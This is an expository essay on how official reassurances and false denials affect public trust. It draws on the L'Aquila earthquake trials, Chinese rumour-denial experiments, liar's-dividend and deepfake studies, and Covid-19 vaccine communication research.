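Alexander and Magni's data leave much unknown. About 70 per cent of the dead had no surviving companion who could explain their choices. At least 44 of the dead had gone back to bed after the tremor at about half past midnight. At least 25 had been very worried about an earthquake, and some worried people slept on a couch near the front door, so fear did not always make people leave the house. Magni also interviewed 250 survivors, but the published results cover what they did during the earthquake and do not compare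 people who had heard the reassurances with people who had not.

Vittorini recalled that all the old people went outside that night, while those who trusted television and science stayed in. More than twice as many pensioners died as their share of the population would predict. This doesn't fit his account well, but it doesn't refute it, because pensioners were frailer and often lived in weaker houses. The reassurance probably kept some people indoors, but nobody can say whether it was a dozen or several hundred.

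### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, a figure given by Eos. More than 5,000 members of the scientific community signed an open letter that treated the case as a prosecution for failing to predict the earthquake. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, said he knew nobody could predict an earthquake. He accused the seven of assessing the risk carelessly and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information.

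In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. He called the experts' analysis "superficial, approximate and generic". Physics World reported that in his written reasons he also blamed the defendants for taking part uncritically in Bertolaso's media operation.

Three appeal judges acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. They cleared him over 16 deaths but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014). According to *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015), the judges accepted that official reassurance had been decisive for some victims. But they held De Bernardinis alone responsible for it, since he had given it to a journalist before the experts met. Billi had faulted the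 scientists for not challenging the energy theory when Barberi raised it in the meeting, but the appeal judges held that the experts could not be responsible for something they had never discussed. They also thought the law setting out the commission's duties was too vague to support a conviction, so the right test was whether the experts had followed the science of the time.

They then decided that the science of the time gave no reason to think the swarm had raised the risk, but this conclusion was weaker. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist at the University of Bologna, told Cartlidge that it was "scientifically false" to say that a cluster does not change the probability of a big earthquake. By 1988, the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues had studied swarms in three other parts of Italy and found that about 2 per cent of medium-sized shocks in a swarm were followed by a major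 earthquake within several days. The scientists could still deserve acquittal, because Boschi had said that a large earthquake was possible, and a poor discussion of risk falls far short of manslaughter. Before the trial, John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University, said that the defendants should not go to jail but deserved a fine or censure for not reminding people how to protect themselves.

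Italy's highest court upheld both outcomes on 20 November 2015 (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). The court rejected the defence's argument that the victims' free choice to stay indoors broke any causal link with the official's words. According to Crispi, it ruled that judges may start from a generalisation about how most people behave in given circumstances, but must then check whether it applies to the particular victim.

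This is a reasonable way to settle a case, but the courts had to rely largely on experience and common sense for the generalisation that most people who hear an official say there is no danger will stop taking precautions. Researchers could test that claim by experiment. The jurist Domenico Notaro, writing in the round table *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), doubts that criminal law suits such cases at all. He argues that the harm grew out of collective disorganisation and that the court had to stretch the concept of negligence to hold one man responsible.

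No known survey compares residents' trust in the authorities before and after the earthquake. Vittorini said he felt betrayed by science, and an Italian geologist told Scienza in rete that there was confusion about what scientists, civil protection officials and local administrators were each responsible for. These are individual impressions. The prosecution may also have made experts less willing to speak. Boschi told Hall that he used to answer journalists' questions but had stopped.

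### Rebutting a prediction and declaring safety

Officials in L'Aquila faced a badly founded prediction and a real hazard at the same time. They were right that Giuliani's radon readings could not show that an earthquake was coming. But the faults, the city's history of earthquakes and the ongoing swarm were still reasons for concern, so officials could have rejected his prediction and still advised people to take precautions.

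Jordan thinks that Giuliani's predictions drew the authorities into giving a yes-or-no answer on whether a larger earthquake would come, which nobody could know. People then took the calming replies as what his commission calls an "anti-alarm", a definite statement that no earthquake will occur. The commission contrasts yes-or-no predictions with forecasts, which give a probability. Jordan told Physics World that the chance of a major earthquake in the week from 31 March was no more than about 1 per cent, though he estimates that the swarm had raised it perhaps a hundredfold.

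An official could truthfully have said: "Radon can't predict earthquakes, so you should ignore warnings based on it. The tremors make a strong earthquake more likely than usual, though still unlikely. They do not reduce the danger. Many buildings here might not survive a strong earthquake. If you usually go outside after a strong shock, we have no reason to tell you to stop." Grandori's study was already two decades old, although Jordan's figures came later and Italy had no system for issuing such forecasts. The statement about buildings would have needed care, because a warning only about old masonry could have misled people in concrete blocks from the 1960s and 1970s. About four in five of the deaths in central L'Aquila happened in the areas of newer concrete buildings.

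This statement would not have justified evacuating the city. In 1985 an earlier head of civil protection ordered the evacuation of several Tuscan villages during an earthquake swarm. No major earthquake came, and prosecutors investigated him for causing panic. Each resident's risk was also small. The L'Aquila earthquake killed about 1 in 265 of the roughly 82,000 people living in the places where anyone died. Given a 1 per cent chance of an earthquake, an average resident's risk of dying that week was about 1 in 26,500, although it was much higher in a weak building.

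Some families who heard all this might have found a 99 per cent chance of safety reassuring enough and sensibly gone to bed. If so, a frank explanation would have saved fewer people than De Bernardinis's words kept indoors. The custom of going outside was older than any official advice, so silence might have protected those families better than either statement, though it would have left Giuliani's predictions unanswered.

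## Government denials that turn out to be false

In Britain and L'Aquila, people learned that officials had been too reassuring at the same time as they learned of the deaths, so nobody can cleanly separate their distrust of the officials from their horror at what had happened. Experimenters can try to separate the two by choosing topics that don't involve deaths. Several have studied false denials, in which officials deny something that later proves true.

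### A rumour about car registration

In early 2012 Wang Lijun, a Chinese vice mayor, fled to an American consulate, and state security officers then took him away. His city government said he was receiving "vacation-style treatment" for his health, and the phrase became a running joke on the Chinese internet. In *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, Wang and Huang (2021) asked how such denials harm a government once people learn the truth.

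An experiment in China used a rumour about the government's policy on registering cars. One group of participants read only the rumour, a second also read the government's denial, and a third read the denial but also learned that the rumour was true. People who read the denial without learning the truth believed the rumour less than those who read only the rumour. Those who learned the truth believed the rumour more and the denial less, and they were less satisfied with how the government handled car registration.

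Three weeks later the researchers went back to the people who had seen the denial exposed as false, and recruited new participants for comparison. Both groups read another rumour followed by another government denial. The returning participants believed the new denial less than the newcomers did and were less satisfied with the government. A journalist's account, Big Think's *Study*, gives no figures but describes the initial loss of satisfaction as slight and the later loss of belief as large. Three weeks is a long time for such an effect to last, since the effect of an attack advertisement, for example, tends to disappear within days.

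The follow-up is weaker evidence than the first survey, though. The original participants were randomly assigned to see the denial exposed or not, but the follow-up compared returning participants with newcomers, a difference that was not random. The returning participants had agreed to take a second survey, and having already spent one survey thinking about rumours and denials might have made them more suspicious. A better comparison group would have been people who had read the first denial and never learned that it was false.

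No group learned that the rumour was true without an official having denied it, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been with the policy and not with the false denial. People may also have doubted the second denial without feeling betrayed, because seeing one rumour confirmed is a reason to take the next one more seriously.

### Official good news

Xiang and Neo (2024), in *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, found that the Chinese government could still gain in public opinion overall after being caught exaggerating. They surveyed about 2,200 people, half about the economy and half about air pollution in Beijing. In the economic half, some read only neutral background. Others also read the official claim that the economy had grown by 6.7 per cent in 2016. The rest read the claim and then a correction citing outside economists and the state's own inspectors, who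 had denounced faked figures in the north-east.

The claim raised support for the government by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. The correction lowered people's belief in official economic data by 4.3 points, but it lowered their support by only 2.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Support was still about 4 points higher than among people who had never read the claim. The results for air pollution were similar, although in that case a Peking University team had found that average pollution was 15 per cent above the official figure.

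These results contradict Wang and Huang's less than they seem to, because the two studies mostly make different comparisons. Wang and Huang compared people who saw a denial exposed as false with people who still had no reason to doubt it. Xiang and Neo also found a fall on that comparison, though a small one. Their more surprising result came from comparing people who saw the falsehood exposed with people who had heard nothing. Wang and Huang did not ask the people who read only the rumour how satisfied they were, so their experiment cannot show whether the government would have done better to say nothing.

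The falsehoods also differed. An economy that grew by less than 6.7 per cent may still have grown quite well, so much of the good news still held after the correction, whereas the car registration rumour was true. Xiang and Neo's participants also answered straight after reading the correction, so the survey could not measure whether distrust affected how they received the next announcement.

### Why rebuttals often fail to restore trust

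A government denial may fail to restore trust even when nobody has shown it to be false. Huang (2017), in *A War of (Mis)Information*, tested this in two 2012 surveys of Chinese internet users. The surveys had 631 and 799 participants, nearly four in five of them in their twenties. Some participants read no rumours, some read rumours that made the government look bad, and others read both the rumours and official rebuttals. The rumours lowered trust in the government. The rebuttals generally reduced belief in the rumours but often failed to restore trust.

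One of the rumours, which followed a high-speed train crash in Wenzhou, claimed that a foreign victim's family had received 30 million euros, while each Chinese family received 915,000 yuan, then about $145,000. The government replied that it had treated every victim the same. Huang wrote in Good Authority, a political science website, that this rebuttal made participants less likely to believe the 30 million euro figure but did not convince them that the government treated Chinese and foreign citizens equally.

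His explanation is that people often take a rumour as a warning about a larger problem. In 2017, another rumour spread that United Airlines had paid $140 million to a passenger dragged off a flight, and Chinese internet users compared the sum with what mistreated people could expect at home. Some brought up a father who had spent five years in jail for seeking more compensation after contaminated baby formula damaged his daughter's kidneys. Correcting the United figure would not address that grievance. Similarly, a woman who hears that her water company hid a leak may come to accept that there was no leak but still think the company would hide one.

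Huang found that a rebuttal could restore trust if it was detailed, vivid and conclusive, or if it came from a well-known person whom the public saw as independent, such as an outspoken critic of the government. A critic's defence of the government is likely to be persuasive because it is unexpected, whereas people expect officials to deny a rumour whether or not it is true. But he thinks such rebuttals are rare. Rumours usually concern matters that are hard to settle, and a critic who regularly defended the government would soon lose their reputation for independence.

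Fears of disaster are often even harder to refute. The officials in L'Aquila could show that no one had ever successfully used radon to predict an earthquake, but no evidence could have shown that an earthquake wouldn't happen.

### Politicians who call true reports false

American researchers have studied false denials mostly in scandals. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that guilty people gain from the existence of fakes. If any recording might be fabricated, someone caught on a real one can claim it is fake.

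Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured this benefit in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some participants then saw no response, while others read an invented statement from the politician calling the story false and misleading. One version of the statement appealed to general uncertainty. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, paraphrases it as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other version blamed the politician's opponents and urged supporters to stand by the politician. Participants were asked whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

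In two of the experiments, with 2,503 people in February 2021 and 4,432 in November 2022, some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a report of it. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with a politician who did not respond. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

| Politician's statement | Written report, 2021 | Written report, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
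|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Blames opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

When a politician denies a written report, the gain in support is fairly large for a statement of a few lines. In the 2021 experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read the report without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read either denial. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable.

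The denials mostly failed against video. The researchers had expected them to be less effective than against written reports, because they thought people would see footage as harder to fake, but they had not predicted that the benefit would vanish. They note that the wording may also have contributed, because a politician who calls a video a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) accuses someone of making it, while a politician who calls a written story false need not make such an elaborate accusation.

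Claims of misinformation may not have added much to a plain denial. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, the appeal to uncertainty earned slightly more support than an apology, by 0.10 standard deviations. Support for a plain denial was not clearly different from support for either. It is also unclear how much the denials worked by changing what people believed. When the researchers asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words, 44 per cent of people who saw no response thought so, compared with about 36 per cent of those who read a denial, but their earlier, vaguer questions had found no clear change in belief.

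In one experiment, some participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's denial, and among them the politician's gain disappeared. The gain without the fact-check was barely detectable, so this is weak evidence that fact-checks work. But politicians caught in a lie ended up roughly level with those who had said nothing. If that is typical, a politician risks little by trying a denial, at least in the minutes after the fact-check.

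### Whether AI-made video has changed the result

These experiments ended in November 2022, before convincing AI-made video became common. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that falsely calling real footage fake did help politicians. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched a clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale, while those who read the apology rated both at about 3.0.

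This does not show that video has lost its advantage over text. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with staying silent, while the German researchers compared it with apologizing, which amounts to admitting to being drunk at work. The apology may have lowered the ratings more than the denial raised them. The German researchers attributed only about a sixth of the difference in ratings to people's suspicion that the video was fake.

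Participants in the study also rated whether the video was technically manipulated, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), with 4 meaning undecided. For one of the politicians, those who had read the apology gave an average rating of 4.1, even though they had just read the politician accepting that the footage was real. Slurred speech is easy to produce by editing, and the question itself may have planted some doubt, but people who treated video as strong evidence would surely have given a lower rating.

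Other recent work suggests that video still affects people more than text, but people readily doubt it when it suits them. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested invented scandals on 2,085 people and found that fake videos substantially damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found deepfakes about as believable as false text or audio. Participants often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the footage showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 106 popular comments on a faked recording of Sudan's military leader. Most commenters who distrusted the recording did so because its message clashed with their politics, not because they had spotted signs of AI.

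How much deniability a politician gets should depend on how common people think fakes are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem in probability. Suppose a viewer thinks that a share *q* of such recordings are fake, and that a detection tool catches a share *s* of the fakes but wrongly flags a share *f* of the real ones. If a recording passes the check, the probability that it is fake is

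*q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose a tool catches 80 per cent of fake recordings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones. If a recording passes, a viewer who thinks one recording in ten is fake should put the chance that this one is fake at about 2 per cent, while a viewer who thinks half are fake should put it at about 17 per cent.

Some people already have reason to suspect that what they see online is fake. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, told CBS News that he thinks half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake (*Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*). *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-made falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity examines. The share of all content must be lower, because fact-checkers pick out suspicious material.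 Even accurate warnings about deepfakes may therefore help a politician dismiss a real recording.

Cameras that attach a digital signature forgers cannot copy would reduce the problem for signed recordings but make it worse for unsigned ones. If nine in ten real recordings were signed and the second viewer saw an unsigned one, the chance that it was fake would rise from 17 to about 68 per cent. This could encourage news organisations to sign their footage, but it would make it harder for a factory worker who had filmed a chemical leak on an old phone to be believed.

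### Gains now and costs later

Together, the experiments suggest that a denial often helps an official at first, whether or not it is true, and that the official loses some or all of that benefit if the denial is shown to be false. The evidence that this also makes the next denial less effective comes mainly from Wang and Huang's follow-up, which had an imperfect comparison group. The finding fits common sense and what people said after the BSE announcement, but the size and duration of the damage are not settled.

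If a false denial causes harm later, the official who made it may not bear that harm. Suppose a denial brings an agency a benefit of 1, exposure would cause it a loss of 5, and the chance of exposure is one half. The agency's expected loss of 2.5 exceeds its gain of 1, so it should not issue the denial. But an official with only a one in five chance of still being in the post when the truth comes out should expect a personal loss of just 0.5. The official therefore benefits from the denial, while successors inherit most of the distrust. This is an inference about officials' incentives, since none of the experiments studied their own choices, and many officials no doubt care about their agency's future or simply dislike lying.

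This incentive can affect even officials who believe what they are saying, as the Phillips Inquiry concluded ministers did about beef. An official who gets credit for calming people now, and will probably have moved on if the reassurance proves false, has less reason to check the evidence. John Gummer offered his daughter the beefburger in 1990, and six years later Stephen Dorrell had to tell Parliament about the deaths. By contrast, the earthquake came six days after Bernardo De Bernardinis's interview, and the courts held him personally responsible.

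Vague denials are even safer, because they contain less to disprove. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. He did not identify the images, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a commentator's newsletter that cites the news agency AFP. He may well have been right, since fake images often circulate alongside real ones. But without knowing which images he meant, nobody could check, and viewers could apply his remark to any footage they disliked.

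### From China to democracies, and from scandals to disasters

Wang and Huang think that Chinese citizens seldom see a government denial proved false, because China has few independent journalists or fact-checkers, and that they remember it when they do. People in democracies see this often, so one more case may change fewer minds. They may also have less trust to lose. Only about one Briton in ten trusted ministers to tell the truth in 1993, while Xiang and Neo describe stated trust in the Chinese government as remarkably high. However, some Chinese participants may have been wary of criticising the government in a survey, in which case they lost more trust than the survey measured.

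Another difference is that belief in rumours against the government usually follows party lines in democracies, whereas Huang found that Communist Party members believed such rumours almost as readily as other people did. Voters in a democracy can also remove a government that has lied to them, and some of their distrust may end when that government leaves office. That would limit the damage to public institutions, but it would also give the incoming party less reason to be careful about its own statements.

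Generalising from scandals to disasters is a bigger step. A voter who is wrong about what a politician said loses almost nothing and so has little reason to look further after a denial, but someone who is wrong about poisoned water may lose a child. Suppose it is worth buying bottled water whenever the chance of poison is above 5 per cent. If a rumour leads a mother to put the chance at 40 per cent and an official denial brings it down to 10, she should still buy the water, even though a survey would show that the denial had a large effect. In L'Aquila the danger was smaller and a night in the car was miserable, so a much smaller change in belief could have kept a family indoors. The experiments on car registration and scandals measured belief, satisfaction and support, but did not ask anyone to take a precaution. Experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic, including one about a mayor, came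 closer to that situation.

Discovering that a denial was false would also probably make survivors of a disaster far angrier than anything a survey experiment could produce. An official who wrongly denies a change in car registration causes some inconvenience, whereas people who believe a false denial of danger may die. But if the disaster is rare, the denial may not be exposed for decades, if ever. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, an official who denies the danger and serves for four years has about a 96 per cent chance of leaving office before it happens.

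## Covid-19 experiments on denial and openness

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers could ask about a danger that frightened many of their participants and precautions that officials wanted people to take. Several teams tested how official statements affected trust and intended behaviour, and often found that a statement changed one but not the other.

### A mayor who denied the outbreak

*Impact of Crisis Communication Strategies on People's Attitudes toward Behavioral Guidelines* (Hirschfeld and Thielsch, 2022) reports an experiment from November 2020 in which 561 German adults read a newspaper story about an outbreak in an invented town, where the infection rate was more than four times the national average. The town had ordered people to wear masks in public at all times and to register private gatherings of more than ten, and had cancelled the village fair. These measures were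 much stricter than Germany's real rules that month.

The story ended with one of five responses from the mayor. In the first, he denied that there was a crisis, saying that most of the infected were young and the town was simply testing more people. In the second, he played down the town's role, saying that commuters had caught the virus elsewhere. In the third, he took responsibility and listed what the town was doing, such as asking other cities for help. In the fourth, he recalled how well the town had coped with the first wave. In the fifth, he was not available for comment. The story also said either that everyone had praised his handling of the first wave or that everyone had criticised it.

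Readers trusted the mayor who denied the crisis much less than a mayor who gave any of the other four responses. Hirschfeld and Thielsch report the differences as Cohen's *f*, which compares the spread between the groups' averages with the variation within each group. Psychologists usually call 0.1 small and 0.4 large. Cohen's *f* was 0.44 for trust, 0.40 for both goodwill and competence, 0.35 for willingness to vote for the mayor and 0.27 for honesty. The other four responses received similar scores overall, so an *f* of 0.44 means that trust in the denying mayor was about 1.1 standard deviations lower, or roughly a point and a half on the seven-point scale.

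But the mayor's response made no clear difference to how useful people thought the precautions were, or to how often they said they would take them. For intentions, the effect size *f* was about 0.06. If that difference is real and comes entirely from the denial, it amounts to about an eighth of a point on a seven-point scale. Hirschfeld and Thielsch calculate that confirming such a small effect would take more than 5,165 participants. They add that the effect might still matter if thousands of people read the statement.

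The mayor's earlier reputation had a modest effect on how people received some of the responses (*f* = 0.14 for trust). Denial was damaging whatever his record. Recalling past success worked well enough for a mayor whom everyone had praised, but for one whom everyone had criticised, where the story itself contradicted the claim, it was almost as damaging as denial. Taking responsibility helped most when the mayor had a bad record.

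Denial may still harm compliance, since three features of the experiment could have hidden an effect. Participants' average intention to take precautions was already 6.05 out of 7, so there was little room for any mayor to raise it. The precautions included washing hands and sneezing into one's arm, which Germans had heard about for months from sources other than the fictional mayor. And in every version the town had imposed the strict rules, so a reader could distrust the mayor and still expect a fine for going without a mask.

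Only about half of those who read his denial picked "denial" as the best description of it, and about a quarter thought he was taking responsibility, presumably because the town had just brought in new rules. This misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since intentions still did not differ when the researchers regrouped people by how they had understood the statement. Four earlier sets of experiments, which varied the reasons given for wearing masks or keeping a distance, had also found small or no effects on intentions.

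One statement from one official probably barely changes precautions that people already take and that the law requires. In L'Aquila the precaution was voluntary and unpleasant, and residents had few other official sources, so a denial could plausibly have mattered much more.

These readers never learned whether the denial was false, unlike the participants in Wang and Huang's experiment. They distrusted it immediately, probably because the infection figures appeared a few lines above it. None of the five mayors told people that their fear was reasonable, so this experiment did not test validation. The mayor who took responsibility came closest to explaining, but he left out what the town did not know.

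### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

Officials promoting a vaccine have a better motive for playing down bad news than a mayor who dislikes his infection figures, because some people who hear about a side effect may refuse a vaccine that would have saved their lives. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested whether vagueness helps. They ran experiments on more than 13,000 people, about half Danes and half Americans, in samples chosen to represent each country. Some read vague, reassuring text about a vaccine, while others read text that openly described either its good features or its drawbacks.

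Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's press release about the research, *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, adds that people became more supportive when open text described neutral or favourable facts. It also says that vague communication lowers acceptance, a stronger claim than the paper's own summary makes.

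An official with good news about a vaccine therefore faces no dilemma, because stating it clearly helps. The choice is harder when the vaccine has a real drawback. Even then, vagueness looks like a poor choice for an official who cares only about this month's vaccinations, because it lowered trust without increasing acceptance. Such an official may be more tempted to state the good features clearly and omit the drawback, which may work until someone else mentions it.

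Michael Bang Petersen, the political scientist who led the research, thinks openness is worthwhile even though it makes some people hesitate at first. In his view, officials can reason with people who hesitate because they read about a side effect, but it is harder to reason with people who hesitate because the authorities seem to be hiding something. He also expects the extra trust to help when people need another dose or when the next health crisis comes.

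That expectation can be put in numbers. Suppose that openness leads 5 fewer people in every 100 to accept a vaccine now, and that the trust it earns leads *g* more people in every 100 to follow each later request. If all the requests matter equally, openness breaks even after 5/*g* later requests, which is five if *g* is 1 and fifty if *g* is 0.1. Petersen and colleagues measured trust and acceptance but not *g*, which depends on how long the trust lasts and how much it changes behaviour. The German experiment gives some reason to fear that *g* is small, because trust in the mayor fell by more than a standard deviation while intentions hardly changed.

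Later writers have sometimes treated the long-term benefit as established. *Vaccine communication*, a review published in May 2026, cites Petersen and colleagues for the claim that openness may "temporarily" reduce acceptance but "ultimately" strengthens trust. The experiments compared people who had read different texts but did not follow them over time to see whether the reluctance faded or the trust lasted.

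### Persuasive and balanced messages

Officials can be open without dwelling on drawbacks. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared an ordinary official text about Covid-19 vaccines with a fuller account. In April 2021 they recruited unvaccinated British adults under 50. Of these, 977 read a text adapted from the National Health Service website, which encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". Another 982 read a balanced version that presented vaccination as a choice. It gave results from a typical trial, the frequency of common side effects and a range for how well the vaccines worked. It also said that nobody knew how long immunity would last, and corrected rumours that the vaccines alter DNA or affect fertility.

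The researchers then repeated the exercise with 1,034 people, using texts about a new nuclear power station. The persuasive text came from government policy documents, and the balanced one again added information about costs, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. The table gives the average trustworthiness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What readers rated | Persuasive text | Balanced text | Clear difference? |
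|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | 5.28 | 5.39 | No |
| Whoever wrote the vaccine text | 5.16 | 5.28 | No |
| Nuclear power information | 4.70 | 4.92 | Yes |
| Whoever wrote the nuclear text | 4.35 | 4.63 | Yes |

For vaccines, the trust ratings were three to five times as likely if readers trusted the balanced and persuasive texts equally as if they did not. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ between the two groups of readers. For nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text a little more, by 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations, but those who read the persuasive text supported the power station more. Kerr and colleagues did not ask about support beforehand, so they cannot tell whether the persuasive text raised it or the balanced text lowered it.

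Prior opinions help explain why the two topics gave different results. People who were already sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power found the balanced text more trustworthy and argued with it less in their heads. Enthusiasts mostly trusted both versions, though the keenest on the vaccines, about 14 per cent, trusted the persuasive text slightly more. Most participants in the vaccine experiment already favoured the vaccines, so the gain among sceptics hardly affected the average, whereas opinion on nuclear power was more evenly divided. A health department that tests its messages on typical members of the public could easily miss the benefit of balance among the people it most needs to reach.

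Kerr and colleagues found that openness did not change people's intentions to get vaccinated, while Petersen and colleagues found that it could lower them. The balanced British text used by Kerr and colleagues contained much good news, including trial results that showed the vaccines working. Petersen and colleagues found the drop when the open text described drawbacks. People were probably responding to what they learned about the vaccine, and only partly to how frank the author seemed. An earlier Cambridge paper, *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, fits this reading. In its first experiment, 2,097 people read about both effectiveness and side effects, and this did not change their intentions.

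The way bad news is presented can matter as much as the amount. The CI Global, a health communication network, summarises an American experiment on the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. One group read the standard leaflet from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Another group also read a summary of harms reported after vaccination: 24 disabilities and 7 possible deaths, out of about 10 million vaccinations. This group trusted the CDC more than those who read only the leaflet, and was more willing to accept the vaccine. A further group also read the detailed report of each case, and their trust and acceptance both fell.

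Thirty-one reports in 10 million is about three in a million, which may have reassured readers of the summary. The individual reports contained no extra deaths, but someone who has read seven accounts of a death is unlikely to think about the other ten million people. In this experiment, acceptance and trust rose together and then fell together, so openness does not always raise trust while lowering acceptance.

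Kerr and colleagues point out that doctors often have a legal duty to inform a patient fully before treatment. By that standard, a balanced text that persuades fewer people has not necessarily failed. But participants did not know who had written either text, so they were rating an anonymous author rather than a minister or agency with a track record.

### When later evidence contradicts the official

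The case for admitting uncertainty rests largely on what happens when an official turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020, before people had heard much about how well the real vaccines worked, they asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60 per cent effective, would "significantly drive down the infection rate" and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. In the same session, everyone then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40 per cent effective.

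Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so admitting uncertainty had not lowered either measure. Afterwards, both groups lost trust and willingness, but those who had heard the confident announcement lost more of each, by about a third of a standard deviation. They ended up clearly less trusting than the other group and somewhat less willing to be vaccinated, though chance could explain the final gap in willingness.

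The cautious representative was wrong too, because 40 per cent is outside the range of 50 to 70. People apparently forgave the error more readily when the speaker had warned them the estimate might be off. But the confident representative also promised an end to restrictions, and the cautious one also gave a reason for the imprecision, so the experiment cannot show how much the range alone protected trust. The participants already had little faith in the government, rating its handling of the pandemic at 2.1 out of 5 on average, and some may have been relieved to hear an official hedge.

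This is the pandemic experiment most similar to the BSE affair, and it supports the idea that a minister who had admitted doubt in 1990 would have left successors in a better position. However, the effect was moderate, and participants saw the contradiction within minutes, whereas in the BSE affair it took six years to emerge.

In other experiments, candour about uncertainty reduced trust. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, reviewed this research for Canada's public health agency and found mixed results. In a Spanish experiment on an imaginary flu outbreak, people trusted the health ministry less when its director expressed uncertainty, even if the director added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks. In a German experiment, people trusted a scientist less when the scientist said that an estimate of how many patients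 develop long Covid was "of limited significance", which is close to telling people to ignore the estimate.

Wording explains some of the disagreement. A vague remark such as "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" tends to lower trust slightly more than a numerical range does. People also dislike hearing experts contradict one another. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect also varies with whether the evidence fits what people already believe. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on officials who admit uncertainty repeatedly, as a long emergency would require. Saying "we don't know yet" may sound honest at first but incompetent by the tenth time, or people may get used to it.

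Officials can also express too much doubt. Under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the CDC changed a web page that had said there was no link between vaccines and autism. The new version stressed uncertainty about a link. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in *Science*, describes an experiment on the change. Researchers split 2,989 American adults into three groups, which read the old statement, the new statement or neither, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. The new statement raised doubts about vaccines and lowered people's intention to get them. According to LISAvienna, a life-science organisation in Vienna, it also lowered their trust in the CDC and made them more sympathetic to typical science-denial arguments, such as quoting studies selectively.

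The CDC's new text reduced both trust and compliance, although it admitted uncertainty, as advocates of openness recommend. The evidence justified the uncertainty that the representative in Batteux and colleagues' study expressed, but not the CDC's, because the scientific consensus is that vaccines do not cause autism. Claiming more doubt than the evidence supports misinforms people, just as over-reassurance does.

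Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) reports a poll in which 50 per cent of American adults trusted the CDC's health recommendations in spring 2026, down from 77 per cent a year earlier. Trust in state health departments fell from 80 to 66 per cent, and in local ones from 82 to 70. The state and local departments had not rewritten the CDC's website, so something broader probably reduced trust in health agencies. But trust in the CDC fell about twice as much, which suggests that the agency's own conduct contributed. The poll cannot separate the effect of the website from that of the year's many other changes of leadership and policy.

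### What hesitant people said about official messages

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted between December 2022 and February 2023, of 763 Germans who had been hesitant about the Covid-19 vaccines. About 35 per cent said that what politicians and scientists had told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Another 12 per cent said it had made them more open-minded, and the rest reported no change.

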